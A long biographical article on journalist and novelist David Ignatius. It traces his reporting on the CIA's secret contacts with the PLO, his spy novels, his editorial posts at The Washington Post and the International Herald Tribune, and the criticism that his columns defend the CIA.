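# David Ignatius: his career as a journalist and spy novelist

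## Harvard, Cambridge and The Wall Street Journal, to 1987

David Ignatius (born 1950) is an American journalist and novelist. He writes a twice-weekly column on foreign affairs for The Washington Post and has published twelve novels, most of them about spies. The Aspen Institute's short biography, *David Ignatius*, lists among his later novels one about hacking, one about the race between America and China to build a quantum computer (which could break widely used encryption if large enough), and one about AI-generated deepfakes.

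Ignatius's journalism and fiction draw on the same sources. He has written about the CIA since the late 1970s, and his first novel began as reporting that he could not publish as fact. This makes his work useful for understanding how American intelligence officers see their jobs, but it has also brought complaints that he shares their view too much.

### Education

Ignatius grew up in Washington. His father, Paul Ignatius, moved there in 1961 to work in the Kennedy administration, became secretary of the Navy in 1967 and was later president of The Washington Post. In the Washington Examiner's *David Ignatius*, a profile from about 2009, Ignatius jokes that anyone who threw a rock in his boyhood neighborhood would probably hit a CIA officer's house. He reported for the student newspaper at St. Albans School. At a talk in Florida in 2018, covered by Boca Magazine, he told of putting on a blazer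 and tie and talking his way backstage at the Howard Theatre to interview the Temptations.

He majored in Social Studies at Harvard College and graduated magna cum laude, but sources disagree about the year. The International Center for Journalists' *David Ignatius, The Washington Post* and the Examiner profile both give 1973. The Harvard Crimson's *A Spy Novel That Doesn't Thrill*, a hostile review of one of his later books in the student newspaper, puts him in the class of 1972. His own student articles, listed under The Harvard Crimson's *David R. Ignatius*, include one about George McGovern's defeat in the presidential election of November 1972. Another opens by saying that Richard Nixon's trip to China took place "a year ago this month", which dates the article to February 1973. He was probably still a student that winter, and may have entered with the class of 1972 and graduated a year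 late.

He then went to King's College, Cambridge, on a Frank Knox Fellowship from Harvard, for a diploma in economics. He had wanted to be an economist. "Thank goodness I was terrible at it", he told visiting high-school students (Mount Madonna School's *Transcript*, 2006).

### Steel, Washington and the Middle East

The World Economic Forum's *David Ignatius* gives the dates of his early jobs. He was an editor at The Washington Monthly, a political magazine, in 1975–76, and then joined The Wall Street Journal, which sent him to Pittsburgh to cover steel until 1978. Carnegie Mellon University's *Washington Post Columnist David Ignatius Looks Ahead After 2024 Election* notes that the industry was collapsing in those years. By Ignatius's account, its main union, the United Steelworkers, was the largest industrial union in the country.

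He had no contacts there, and his education didn't help. He bought a light blue leisure suit, drove up and down the Monongahela River to union halls and mill bars, and bought people drinks. His best source was the president of a union local who wrestled professionally at weekends as "Jumpin' Johnny DeFazio". Ignatius told the Mount Madonna School students that DeFazio slipped him notes of the union's negotiations with the companies. Ignatius took his future wife, Eve Thornberg, to one of DeFazio's matches on their first date. Within a year he was breaking stories that other reporters had to follow. He remembered walking through a hotel lobby full of union negotiators who were all reading the Journal because he had just got hold of the industry's bargaining position.

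Ignatius told the Washington Examiner that intelligence work is mostly waiting and preparation, and then a moment when one person trusts another enough to tell him something he had not planned to tell. He thinks he understands intelligence work because it is so much like reporting.

From 1978 to 1980 he covered the Justice Department, the CIA and the Senate in Washington. In 1980 the Journal made him its Middle East correspondent. He stayed most often in Beirut, and covered the Lebanese civil war and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon. He also reported on the Iran–Iraq war from Basra, which nearly made him miss his own wedding, and once lived for two weeks with a Palestinian stonecutter's family in a West Bank village to describe life under occupation. He returned home to become the paper's chief diplomatic correspondent in 1984, and won the Edward Weintal Prize for diplomatic reporting the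 next year. The story that mattered most for the rest of his career, however, was one he had brought with him to Beirut.

### "Our man in the PLO"

*David Ignatius on Becoming a Novelist*, an undated essay on his website, is Ignatius's fullest account of how he became a novelist. He traces this to the summer of 1980, when he was preparing to leave Washington and someone let slip that the Israelis had assassinated "our man in the PLO" the year before. American diplomats were not supposed to talk to the PLO, the Palestine Liberation Organization led by Yasser Arafat. The informant refused to go on, but after a little research Ignatius concluded that the dead man had to be Ali Hassan Salameh, Arafat's chief of intelligence. Israeli officials called Salameh the "Red Prince" and held him partly responsible for the attack at the 1972 Munich Olympics in which eleven Israeli athletes died.

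Knowing the name was not enough to print anything. In Beirut, Ignatius spent as many afternoons as he could with a Palestinian he was sure knew the story. This man eventually pointed him to a Lebanese man who knew the details, whom Ignatius then had to track down. Ignatius told the Mount Madonna School students that most of his sources were Arabs, who talked because they were proud of the connection and thought it had done some good. He said he would take one thing he knew, guess at a second, and ask a question that implied he already knew the second. The source would then assume there was no harm in telling him a third.

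The Journal published the resulting article on its front page in February 1983, more than two years after the tip. The article opened with Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, telling President Carter that Salameh was dead. It quoted several former American officials by name, who confirmed that Salameh had helped the United States and that his help had saved lives. This is a little hard to reconcile with Ignatius's statement to the students that almost no Americans would talk to him. Perhaps the officials spoke to him late in his reporting, to confirm what he had already learned in Beirut.

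The CIA officer behind the relationship was Robert Ames, a case officer, someone who recruits and runs secret sources. Ignatius knew this but left the name out because he thought publishing it might get Ames killed.

Part of the story had become public in July 1981, when Doyle McManus reported in the Los Angeles Times that the United States had been in secret contact with the PLO for at least seven years. *Secret US talks with PLO continue, newspaper says*, a short summary of his report in The Christian Science Monitor, says the contacts began in 1974 under Henry Kissinger and covered the safety of American diplomats as well as the chances of peace. It also says that in 1976 American diplomats and intelligence officers got the PLO's help in protecting an evacuation from Beirut. The summary does not mention Salameh. Ignatius added an account of Salameh's place at the center of the contacts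 and a claim about his relationship with the CIA.

### Was Salameh a CIA agent?

That claim has not held up entirely. Ignatius writes on his website that the CIA "recruited" Salameh as an asset (a person who secretly gives an intelligence service information or help) and "had run him off and on". In 2006 he told the students that the agency had run Arafat's intelligence chief for ten years "as its man". The historian Kai Bird gives a different account in *The Good Spy*, his 2014 biography of Ames.

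Bird gave his version at a public event, transcribed as the Brookings Institution's *The Good Spy* (2014). In 1969 Ames, a steelworker's son from Philadelphia with good Arabic, met Mustafa Zein, a young Lebanese businessman and close friend of Salameh. Zein arranged for the two men to see each other at a café in Beirut. The plan was for Ames to walk past the table while Zein put a hand on Salameh's shoulder, so that Salameh would know whom he was going to meet later. Salameh instead stood up and held out his hand. A few days later they talked in a safe house. Ames seems to have intended to recruit Salameh at first, but he soon decided that Salameh would never take money or sign anything, and befriended him instead.

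Other CIA officers wanted a firmer arrangement with Salameh. A controlled agent takes direction from the service that runs him, usually for pay, and CIA practice was to distrust sources who were not under control. The agency therefore tried to recruit him as a paid agent. The Washington Times' *The Good Spy* (2014), a review of the biography, puts the offer at $300,000 a month and reports that Salameh angrily refused it. Ignatius dates the attempt to 1970, while Bird, speaking from memory at Brookings, said 1972. Ames also relied on sources he did not control in other cases. According to The National Interest's *The Secret Life of Robert Ames*, he was not a star by the usual measure of how many spies he had recruited, because he thought friendship and parallel interests often achieved more.

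Salameh's life came to depend on this distinction. In 1978 an officer of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, asked one of Ames's superiors whether Salameh was the CIA's man. Bird told the Brookings Institution audience that the question set off a debate inside the agency. Salameh had never taken the CIA's money, so the accurate answer was no, but Mossad would have taken that to mean it was free to kill him. The CIA decided not to answer. On January 22, 1979, a Mossad team killed Salameh in Beirut by blowing up a car packed with explosives as his convoy passed it.

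Bird's evidence is good. He had about 150 pages of Ames's letters, more letters that Zein had kept, and interviews with over forty retired intelligence officers. But he also had reason to like Ames, who had been his next-door neighbor in Saudi Arabia when Bird was a boy, and his account has gaps because the CIA gave him no official help. Ignatius has still accepted the main point. In *How to do spying right*, his column reviewing the biography, he wrote that Salameh had a CIA cryptonym, MJTRUST/2, but "was never a controlled agent", and he treated this as the heart of the story. Ignatius's website still has the older wording. "Asset" is defensible because Salameh did so much for the Americans, including having his men guard the embassy after the civil war began, but "recruited" and "run" are much harder to defend.

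Ignatius's 1983 article in the Journal may have been more careful than his later shorthand. *Life and Death of a Terrorist*, Markham's review of a book about Salameh in The New York Times that July, quoted the article as calling Salameh a "backdoor channel" between the United States and the PLO.

### The embassy bombing

On April 18, 1983, two months after the article appeared, Ignatius went to the American embassy in Beirut to interview a military attaché. He left at about 12:30 and walked back up the hill to his hotel. Just after one o'clock he heard an explosion, the loudest he had heard in the city. A suicide bomber had driven a truck bomb into the embassy. By the time Ignatius had run back down, Marines were standing around the site.

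Ames, by then the CIA's senior analyst for the region, was inside on a visit from Washington. One of Ignatius's Lebanese sources, who had planned to have dinner with Ames that night, told Ignatius late in the day that Ames was missing. The State Department confirmed his death the next day. The bomb killed 62 others, according to the Middle East Forum's *The Time the CIA Took a Terrorist to Disneyland*. Ignatius writes that the dead included every member of the CIA station (the agency's office in a foreign country, usually inside the embassy) who was in Beirut that day.

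Nothing connects the bombing to the front-page article that had just exposed the operation Ames ran. Ignatius had kept Ames's name out of the paper. When asked at the Brookings Institution whether the bombers knew Ames was there, Bird said he had found no evidence that they did. Ames had proposed the trip himself, switched his itinerary at the last minute, and arrived only the day before. A former CIA employee in the audience said she found the coincidence hard to believe but offered no evidence against it. Bird blames Iranian intelligence officers, helped by Syria, for the attack. A federal court in Washington also held Iran responsible, in a civil suit that Iran did not contest.

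Ames's Arab contacts had been deeply attached to him, and after his death they had almost nobody to talk to about him. Ignatius describes himself as the only American left in town who really knew the story. The contacts knew that he did, so they came to him. In their grief they told him things he had not been able to get in two years of asking, down to what he calls the "wiring diagram details" of intelligence operations.

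### *Agents of Innocence*

Ignatius (2011) explained in *Why I Write* that some of what he had heard was too detailed to publish in a newspaper and included the names of people who were still at risk. He instead wrote a roman à clef, a novel in which real people and events appear under invented names. This let him describe how the operation worked while changing the people.

Ignatius had never written a novel and didn't know how to move characters around or divide the time. A friend who was both a novelist and a journalist suggested opening each chapter with a dateline, as a newspaper story does, to fix when and where the scene took place. At first he kept a framed picture of Ames, cut from the Washington Post obituary, on his desk as he worked. After a few weeks he put it in a drawer because he had decided that a novel seems real because of where it departs from life, and that if he stuck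 to Ames he would end up with a 120,000-word newspaper story.

A dozen publishers turned down the manuscript of *Agents of Innocence* before W. W. Norton accepted it. Ignatius then rewrote it into what he described to the Boca Magazine audience as "a book people wanted to read", and Norton published it in September 1987. He had left the Journal for The Washington Post the year before.

In the novel, Ames became Tom Rogers, a CIA officer who arrives in Beirut in September 1969 and still believes that honesty counts for something in espionage. Salameh became Jamal Ramlawi, a rising young man in Fatah, the PLO faction led by Arafat, who is called only the Old Man. The novel keeps most of the public history but changes some details. Publishers Weekly's *Agents of Innocence* (1987) lists the 1970 war between Jordan and the Palestinian guerrillas, the rise of the Black September organization, the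 Munich massacre and the breakdown of the Lebanese state. The plot continues to the destruction of the embassy. *Shame Is Like Our Mothers*, David Lamb's review for the Los Angeles Times, describes Rogers and Ramlawi finally meeting in a CIA safe house in Kuwait, whereas Bird writes that Ames and Salameh met in Beirut.

The novel is rather exact about the question of control. Ramlawi feels like a traitor for being in the room and insists that he will never be an American agent, but he passes Rogers information anyway. Rogers then has to work out what he owes to a source who represents the other side, which is close to the problem Ames's superiors faced when Mossad asked its question in 1978. Ignatius put this ambiguity in the novel 27 years before Bird documented it, though he continued to use the word "recruited" in his own one-line summaries of the case.

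Reviewers liked the book, mainly for its realism. Publishers Weekly praised it for sticking to the CIA's proper job of gathering intelligence from many sources and for leaving out "fanciful adventure". Lamb compared it to Graham Greene and admitted that Ignatius had learned Lebanon better than he had. Lamb had reported from Beirut at the same time and had often crossed paths with Ignatius, so he was well placed to check the details but may also have been inclined to be kind. Decades later, in Five Books' *Books by David Ignatius*, the ex-spy and novelist Charles Beaumont called the book brilliant and thought it "no coincidence" that the CIA had given it a kind of official endorsement.

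How far that endorsement went is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from Ignatius. In his column on Bird, he wrote that both the 1983 article and the novel "vexed the agency". In the NPR interview Inskeep (2020), *In 'The Paladin,' Ignatius Navigates The Line Between Truth, Fiction*, he said that the CIA "initially flipped out" over how much he had found out, then decided that the book showed what its officers really do. He has been told that instructors give it to trainees, and officers he meets abroad say they have given copies to parents or spouses to explain their jobs. The most concrete evidence is a reading list that Ignatius says was on the CIA's website for many years, which included the novel with the note: "Though a novel, senior officers say this book is not fiction." The agency also kept a clipping of Lamb's review, which it released in 2012, but it filed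 much of what newspapers printed about the CIA.

Ignatius returned to the novel's subject, the CIA's secret dealings with the PLO, in several more newspaper articles in the late 1980s, when he was an editor at the Post.

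## Editor in Washington and Paris, 1986 to 2003

Ignatius gave up full-time reporting when he joined The Washington Post in 1986, and he worked mainly as an editor for the next thirteen years. He first edited Outlook, the Post's Sunday section of opinion and ideas. According to ICFJ, it covered politics, economics, foreign policy and intellectual trends, a similar range to his later column. He ran Outlook until 1990, then the foreign desk until 1992, and took over business news in 1993. *Agents of Innocence* came out while he was at Outlook, and he published four more novels by the end of the 1990s.

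### The foreign desk and the invasion of Kuwait

Ignatius became foreign editor in 1990, the year Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Post's Cairo correspondent, Caryle Murphy, had flown to Kuwait as Saddam Hussein's threats against the country grew. In a report dated July 31, she wrote that Iraq had nearly 100,000 troops close to the border, more than three times as many as a week earlier. Iraq invaded two days later. Time reported that Murphy was the only American journalist in Kuwait when the invasion began.

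Murphy avoided the Iraqi forces for nearly a month before she escaped to Saudi Arabia. According to PBS's *Reporting America at War*, the Kuwaiti resistance had one of the few working telephones in the country and helped her file many of her stories. The Post printed some without her name to hide that she was there.

Caryle Murphy's dispatches won the 1991 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting. The Pulitzer Prizes also list Serge Schmemann of The New York Times as a winner in the category that year, for his coverage of German reunification. Ignatius's official biographies mention Murphy's prize as one for coverage he supervised. Editors normally take credit for such work, but the citation in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by Caryle Murphy* is for her own reporting from occupied Kuwait, some of which she filed while in hiding. Time also credits her, not her editors, with the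 decision to go there.

### *SIRO*

Ignatius's second novel, *SIRO*, appeared in April 1991, about a year after he became foreign editor. In it, an aging CIA man named Stone wants to put the agency back on the offensive against the Soviet Union, and secretly tries to stir up nationalism in its Muslim republics in Central Asia. He uses Alan Taylor, the disillusioned CIA chief in Istanbul, and Anna Barnes, a new officer who had been studying Ottoman history at Harvard. Taylor and Barnes recruit an odd collection of helpers, including an Armenian dissident and an Uzbek who once worked for the Nazis and now lives among Orthodox Jews in Brooklyn. Taylor is having an affair with Barnes but still gives her the most dangerous part of the mission.

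*Agents of Innocence* was about a case officer who tried to treat a source honestly, while *SIRO* is about officers who break their own agency's rules because they think they know better. The book blog Mal Warwick on Books notes the lack of gunfights and car chases in *SIRO* and says its chapters alternate among the three main characters.

The publisher planned a first printing of 75,000 copies of *Siro* and a $100,000 advertising campaign, according to Publishers Weekly, whose very favorable review ranked Ignatius with Graham Greene for his knowledge of espionage. In a New York Times review quoted on Ignatius's website, Robin Winks said the novel had the "subtle and complex view of the world" one would expect of the Post's foreign editor.

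### Business news and *The Bank of Fear*

In 1993 Ignatius became assistant managing editor for business news. The Post expanded its business coverage significantly under him, and the Society of American Business Editors and Writers named it one of the best large newspapers for business in 1995 and 1996.

*The Bank of Fear*, a novel about hidden money, came out in June 1994, about a year into this job. Sam Hoffman, a private financial investigator in London and the son of a retired CIA officer, looks into an Iraqi businessman, Nasir Hammoud, after Hammoud's Filipino cook accuses him of murdering the cook's wife. Hoffman's questions get Lina Alwan, an Iraqi woman who works for Hammoud, into serious trouble with her boss, and she has to bring Hammoud down or be killed.

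Alwan's computer work puts her at the center of the plot. She is a computer specialist who supervises the accounting systems at Hammoud's London headquarters, a front for the Iraqi government. In FictionDB's summary of *The Bank of Fear*, she innocently comes across a suspicious computer file at about the time Iraq's ruler is assassinated. Iraqi, Israeli and American agents then come after her. The chase also involves encrypted passwords, Swiss bank accounts and a missing $158 million.

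The internet is also part of the story, but it is hard to tell how much it mattered to the book's first readers. The publisher's description for a later edition, W. W. Norton's *The Bank of Fear* (2013), advertises a trip to "the mysterious corners of the just-budding Internet", but neither of the two main book-trade reviews from 1994 mentions the internet. Kirkus Reviews' *The Bank of Fear* (1994) treats the passwords as part of the financial intrigue and credits them to Ignatius's knowledge of international finance.

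The two reviews of *The Bank of Fear* (1994) disagreed about nearly everything else. Kirkus Reviews called Alwan "an unforgettable hero" and admired the portrait of Iraqis living abroad. Publishers Weekly found the book clumsy, the dialogue trite, and Alwan's change from timid accountant to wily spy impossible to believe.

### *A Firing Offense*

Ignatius's next novel, *A Firing Offense*, published in May 1997, was much closer to his own working life. It is about a newspaper reporter who starts by taking information from the CIA and ends up running errands for it. The title refers to the fact that a reporter who gets involved with an intelligence service in this way can expect to be fired.

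The narrator is Eric Truell, Paris bureau chief of a fictional newspaper called the New York Mirror. The novel opens at the funeral of Arthur Bowman, the paper's revered chief diplomatic correspondent (a title Ignatius had held at The Wall Street Journal). Truell then recounts how Bowman died. A hostage crisis in a French restaurant leads Truell to call a source in the CIA, who puts him in touch with Rupert Cohen, a disaffected officer who hopes that feeding Truell secrets will get him hired as a journalist. With Cohen's help, Truell breaks a story that brings down the French defense minister.

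So far Truell has accepted a leak from someone with a motive of his own, as many reporters do. But Cohen goes on to argue that the Mirror might as well hire a former spy because it already employs a current one. He claims that Bowman has been taking money from the French government for years. Truell tells his editor, who refuses to believe it, and Truell doesn't have the nerve to insist. He then takes the accusation to Tom Rubino, the head of the CIA's European division, and becomes a source himself by giving an intelligence service information about a colleague.

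Rubino soon wants something in return. Cohen has been passing Truell material about biological weapons in China, and Truell and Bowman travel to Beijing together to pursue the story. Bowman knows by now that Truell suspects him, but he doesn't know that Rubino has asked Truell to carry a message telling a Chinese contact how to escape. The request is hard to refuse because the man may be trapped without the message, but delivering it risks both reporters' lives without Bowman's consent.

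Ignatius had faced a milder version of this problem when he kept Robert Ames's name out of his 1983 article. He withheld one name from his readers and was still working only for his newspaper, while Truell is carrying out a task the CIA gave him.

The novel also explains why the line is easy to cross. In a passage that Mal Warwick on Books quotes, Truell reflects that he and a CIA officer "had done much the same work", since both made a living by coaxing information out of reluctant people. The officer paid these people and called them agents, while Truell called them sources. Ignatius has said much the same about himself in interviews. By the time critics accused him of being too close to the CIA, he had already written this novel, in which that kind of closeness ruins a reporter's judgment and endangers a colleague.

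Reviewers differed over how seriously to take this. Publishers Weekly's *A Firing Offense* (1997) read the novel as an argument that reporters help to make the news they cover, often without realizing it because they believe in their own objectivity. Truell's reporting helps to topple a government and force an American senator out of a presidential race, which gives this reading some support. The Kirkus Reviews (1997) critic enjoyed the book more as a dark comedy and found Truell's crash course in CIA procedure "hilarious", but warned that the plot might puzzle readers once they had finished.

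Journalists liked the newsroom scenes. Ignatius's website quotes David Remnick calling the Mirror the truest picture he had seen of an "ego-mad passionate newsroom", and Ben Bradlee calling Truell the "coolest, smartest journalist that fiction ever produced". Both knew the subject, but neither was a neutral judge, because both had worked at the Post, Bradlee as executive editor and Remnick as a Moscow correspondent. Paramount Pictures and Tom Cruise bought the film rights for more than a million dollars but never made the film.

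### The column and *The Sun King*

Ignatius left the business desk to write a column for the Post's op-ed page. The first column probably appeared in January 1999, the date ICFJ gives. A short biography from the Council on Foreign Relations says he started in 1998, but ICFJ's date is more exact and fits the Aspen Institute's statement that he ran business news until 1999.

Ignatius's twice-weekly column covered politics and economics around the world. A news service that the Post ran with the Los Angeles Times distributed it to more than 600 newspapers. In 2000 it won the Gerald Loeb Award for Commentary. The Loeb Awards are for business and financial journalism, so the judges were presumably rewarding the column's economic coverage. Ignatius had edited business news for six years before he began the column.

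His fifth novel, *The Sun King*, came out in September of the column's first year. It largely leaves out spies. Sandy Galvin, a charming billionaire, buys a great Washington newspaper, the Sun and Tribune, to win back Candace Ridgway, who left him when they were at Harvard and is now the paper's foreign editor. David Cantor, the cynical editor of a deeply indebted society magazine, narrates the story and gives Galvin inside information about the paper. The book is modeled on *The Great Gatsby*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's novel about a rich man who tries to recover a lost love.

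Ignatius denied that the fictional Sun and Tribune was the Post. Kirkus Reviews (1999) didn't believe him and called it "a dead ringer". *The Sun King*, in Publishers Weekly, also noted the likeness, since both were serious, family-owned papers. *Perfect Pitch*, in the Los Angeles Times, said the paper was "very definitely not the Post", but was describing it after Galvin had taken over and begun running it in the style of the tabloid owner Rupert Murdoch. Ignatius seems to have started with a paper very like the Post and then imagined what a rich outsider might do to it. In 2013 the billionaire Jeff Bezos bought the Post from the Graham family.

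### The International Herald Tribune

In September 2000 Ignatius moved to Paris to become executive editor of the International Herald Tribune, an English-language daily. The Post and The New York Times had been partners in it since 1967. Los Angeles Times' *Herald-Tribune Stake Sold* (1991) reports that they came to own half each by buying out a third shareholder. Ignatius was therefore working for two companies that competed in the United States.

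The International Herald Tribune had 24 printing sites and was distributed in more than 180 countries, according to The Washington Post Company's *Donald E. Graham Named Co-Chair of the International Herald Tribune* (2001). Its editors could draw on nearly 100 correspondents from its own staff and the foreign staffs of its two parent papers. Ignatius traveled widely and met national leaders in Europe and Asia. He continued his Post column but cut it to once a week.

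After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ignatius recalls, "everyone began screaming for intelligence from inside Al Qaeda". On September 17 he published "Lessons from the Middle East on Penetrating Terror Networks", a column written in Paris that explained how the CIA's operation with the PLO had worked. That operation was the story that had made him a novelist, and it was now an example of something the agency badly needed to do again. His website lists the column under The New York Times, but it may well have run in the Herald Tribune, which the Times half-owned and later took over.

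By then the Herald Tribune was losing money. In the company blog post *NYTimes bullies WPost into selling IHT*, Henry Copeland (2002) cited a source who put the loss at $10 million in 2001 and expected another $7.8 million in 2002. Circulation was at a record 263,000, but advertising from travel and mobile-phone companies had collapsed.

The Post was willing to cover the losses until business improved, according to an internal memo that Copeland quoted, but the Times was not. The Times told the Post that if it did not sell its half, the Times would start its own international edition and block any new money for the Herald Tribune. Donald Graham, the chairman of the Post's parent company, agreed to sell that October, "with great reluctance and sadness, and little choice", according to the memo. This was the Post's account, but Arthur Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, later confirmed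 part of it. Poynter (2013) quotes him as saying that a separate international edition was "one of the options we considered".

The companies announced a letter of intent on October 22, 2002. The Washington Post Company (2003) announced on January 2 that the $65 million sale was complete. The Times had already chosen Walter Wells as the paper's managing editor, and MediaPost reported that he would answer to the Times's executive editor, Howell Raines. Ignatius went back to writing twice a week for the Post's op-ed page that January, two months before the United States invaded Iraq.

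## A columnist on war and the CIA, 2003 to 2013

Ignatius's column runs on the Post's opinion pages, but he thinks of it mainly as reporting. In a 2023 interview in The Armenian Mirror-Spectator, *David Ignatius Has His Ear to the Ground*, he said that he doesn't often have strong opinions and tries in every column "to tell you something that you don't know". For example, he had recently written about tunnel warfare in Gaza because he was fascinated that the subject had its own specialists, weapons and lore.

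Some of his material comes from travel. He interviewed Syrian president Bashar al-Assad and Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Lebanon's Hezbollah. Early in the Syrian civil war he crossed the border with smugglers and went to Aleppo, a trip he called "exceedingly dangerous" and does not expect to repeat. He judges such risks by how much readers get out of them.

Much of the rest comes from officials, often unnamed. Ignatius expects readers to trust that he is confident of what he prints, and that he has a reason when he attributes something to the top level of the Pentagon. Readers usually can't see why the official talked to him, but for one of his best-known columns, some of the officials' emails are now public.

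### Bin Laden's papers

American forces killed Osama bin Laden at his house in Pakistan in May 2011 and took his papers. On March 16, 2012, Ignatius published a column, based on some of them, reporting that bin Laden had ordered attacks on the aircraft of President Obama and General David Petraeus. Bin Laden thought that killing Obama would make Joe Biden president, and that Biden was so unprepared that the United States would fall into crisis. NPR (2012) carried the story the same day. Ignatius called the plot against Obama "probably bluster", since al-Qaeda apparently had no weapons that could shoot the planes down.

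The emails, which the CIA (2019) released seven years later, begin the day before. Tommy Vietor, a White House spokesman, told press officers at several agencies that officials had sorted some of the papers by theme, to show the press where doing so could bring a "strategic communications benefit". The first set covered al-Qaeda's weaknesses and internal disputes, and only Ignatius had seen it. Vietor expected the column to describe a "fractured, weakened" al-Qaeda and a "brooding" bin Laden, cut off from his organization by American counterterrorism. The published column also describes bin Laden as brooding, but over the harm al-Qaeda had done to its reputation by killing Muslims. The next morning Vietor sent the agencies talking points to accompany the column.

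The CIA press office had not known about the arrangement. One of its officers told another reporter, off the record, that a detail in the column was not new and that the office had discussed several of the main points with her the year before.

The blog emptywheel (2012) complained that Ignatius had accepted a motivated leak and that Politico had treated it as a great scoop. The emails support the first complaint, showing that the White House picked both the documents and the columnist and wanted al-Qaeda to look weak. Ignatius told readers that a senior administration official had given him an exclusive look at some of the documents, but they could not have guessed that officials had assembled the set to make a point. He still chose what to print from it, including bin Laden's opinion of Biden, which the White House is unlikely to have welcomed in an election year.

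Ignatius wrote at least one more column based on the papers. In a passage reposted by the journalist Antony Loewenstein, he described a 21-page letter to bin Laden from Adam Gadahn, an American-born adviser who wrote like a media planner advising a client.

### Iraq

Ignatius supported the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In a column that November he called it perhaps the most idealistic war of modern times, and argued that its only coherent rationale was removing a tyrant and making a democratic future possible. By then the American search for Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction had found none, so the column is better evidence of how he defended the war afterwards than of why he first backed it. But its reasoning fits how he described himself to The Armenian Mirror-Spectator. He said he has an idealistic side, which favors using American power to help people reach a better world,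 and a realist side, which comes from having seen many disasters and made many mistakes of judgment.

Ignatius told the Washington Examiner in 2009 that he wished he had some of his Iraq columns back. His doubts were already plain in a 2007 Harper's interview, *Six Questions for David Ignatius about Body of Lies*, in which he objected to the way America was leaving Iraq as much as to its having gone in. He said America's fatal flaw in intelligence operations was "seduction and abandonment". It persuades people to risk their lives for its vision, then leaves them when things go wrong. He thought this was happening again in Iraq. He quoted a speech from the end of *Agents of Innocence*, in which a Lebanese character tells the Americans that they leave the friends who trusted them most to die, and said almost every word would apply to Iraq.

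By 2023 he was also criticizing his own coverage of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. He said it had been easy to report a general's new three-point plan for progress over the next 18 months, and much harder to ask whether the whole approach made sense. He thinks that sources have seldom deceived him, because attempts at manipulation are fairly obvious, and that the big mistakes are the assumptions everyone shares.

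### The charge that he defends the CIA

The argument over Ignatius and the CIA was fiercest in 2009, when the new Obama administration had to decide what to do about the agency's treatment of al-Qaeda prisoners under George W. Bush. Writing in Salon (2009) that January, the lawyer and columnist Glenn Greenwald called Ignatius a spokesman for Washington's "most conventional wisdom". Ignatius had praised Obama's reluctance to investigate past wrongdoing as realism that would disappoint "liberal score-settlers". Greenwald objected that this treated the basic principle that officials must obey the law like anyone else as a partisan grudge. He suspected that many journalists opposed investigations because they had themselves supported the abuses or looked away.

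In April Obama released the Justice Department memos that had declared the CIA's harsh interrogation methods legal. Ignatius (2009) wrote that America would be better off in the long run for Obama's decision to expose torture and ban it. In the next sentence, the last of the column, he warned that "the sunlight of exposure" should not blind the country's "shadow warriors". Greenwald, in a piece carried by Common Dreams (2009), cited that last line as evidence that Ignatius had condemned the release. The American Prospect read the column as clearly supporting the release, with a lot of handwringing about CIA morale.

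Greenwald's criticism about accountability was better founded. In the same column, Ignatius urged Obama to resist a special prosecutor, limit any congressional inquiry, and have a commission review the secret evidence in private. Apart from Obama, he quoted only unnamed current or former officials, one of whom said the memos had "hit the agency like a car bomb in the driveway".

In July, Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, repeated the charge in *WPost's Ignatius Defends CIA Crimes* (Goodman, 2009), calling Ignatius "the mainstream media's apologist" for the agency. The day before, Ignatius (2009), in *Kicking The CIA (Again)*, had argued against appointing a prosecutor to investigate CIA interrogators. HeraldNet ran the full text as *CIA as political football*. In it he gave three reasons: Justice Department lawyers had considered the same internal CIA report five years earlier and decided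 against prosecution, criminal intent would be almost impossible to prove against officers who had followed the department's own advice, and the process would wreck careers and morale. He also called the interrogations "a dark chapter in American history that should never be repeated".

Goodman replied that the Justice Department of those years was part of the problem, and that most CIA employees wanted to work within the law and would not be demoralized by seeing it enforced. His best point was that some officers had gone far beyond what the memos allowed. Ignatius's argument about intent covers only officers who followed the guidance. For the others, Ignatius relied on the earlier decision not to prosecute, and he described their conduct as "kicks, threats and other abuse". Attorney General Eric Holder appointed a prosecutor that August, and the investigation ended three years later without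 charges. One of Ignatius's sources had predicted that nobody would go to jail, but Goodman also wanted an inquiry for what it would reveal.

Goodman believed this was because Ignatius depended on a small group from the CIA's clandestine service, which runs spies and covert operations, and heard only their side of a much larger agency. As a former analyst, he knew how the cultures of the analysts and the clandestine service differed, though he may have shared some of the analysts' resentment. Some of his details are wrong or doubtful. He misnamed Ignatius's first novel "Agents of Influence" and said that Robert Ames had supplied its material, whereas Ignatius mostly credits Ames's Arab contacts.

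A week later, Goodman's *WPost Writer Weeps Again for the CIA* (2009) discussed a secret CIA program to kill al-Qaeda operatives in friendly countries. The agency had never killed anyone under the program and had never briefed Congress on it. Goodman said Ignatius had implied that no investigation was needed because "nobody had been killed". Ignatius's column, published by HeraldNet as *Behind the CIA's assassination program*, doesn't argue that. The quoted words come from a passage on why CIA director Leon Panetta was worried about the program. Ignatius ended the column by hoping that a House inquiry would find out why Congress wasn't told and why the program didn't work.

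Ignatius's omission is more telling. He mentioned that the CIA had once trained a team of Lebanese to assassinate people involved in the 1983 Beirut bombings, but not that, by Goodman's account, the team set off a car bomb in the city in 1985 that killed 80 people and missed its target. Ignatius had made his name in Beirut and would have known about the 1985 bombing.

Others made the charge more crudely. Harper's (2009) called him the official spokesman of the "CIA torture team". Micah Zenko, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Drone Strikes and Public Debate* (2012), called him "the CIA's favored receptacle of leaked classified information". Zenko was replying to a column that had criticized the Obama administration for acknowledging covert drone strikes. Goodman repeated the charge in CounterPunch's *The Washington Post's David Ignatius Remains the Leading Apologist for the CIA* (2025).

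### His criticism of the agency

Ignatius has often criticized the CIA. After a Jordanian double agent killed seven of its employees at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, Ignatius wrote in *How the CIA Can Improve its Operations in Afghanistan* (2010) that the agency might have made its deadliest mistake ever. He said the agency had underestimated al-Qaeda and overestimated its own skills. A few days earlier, in *Two Attacks Highlight Counterterrorism's Bureaucratic Bog* (2010), he had blamed procedures that were meant to prevent mistakes but might make them more likely.

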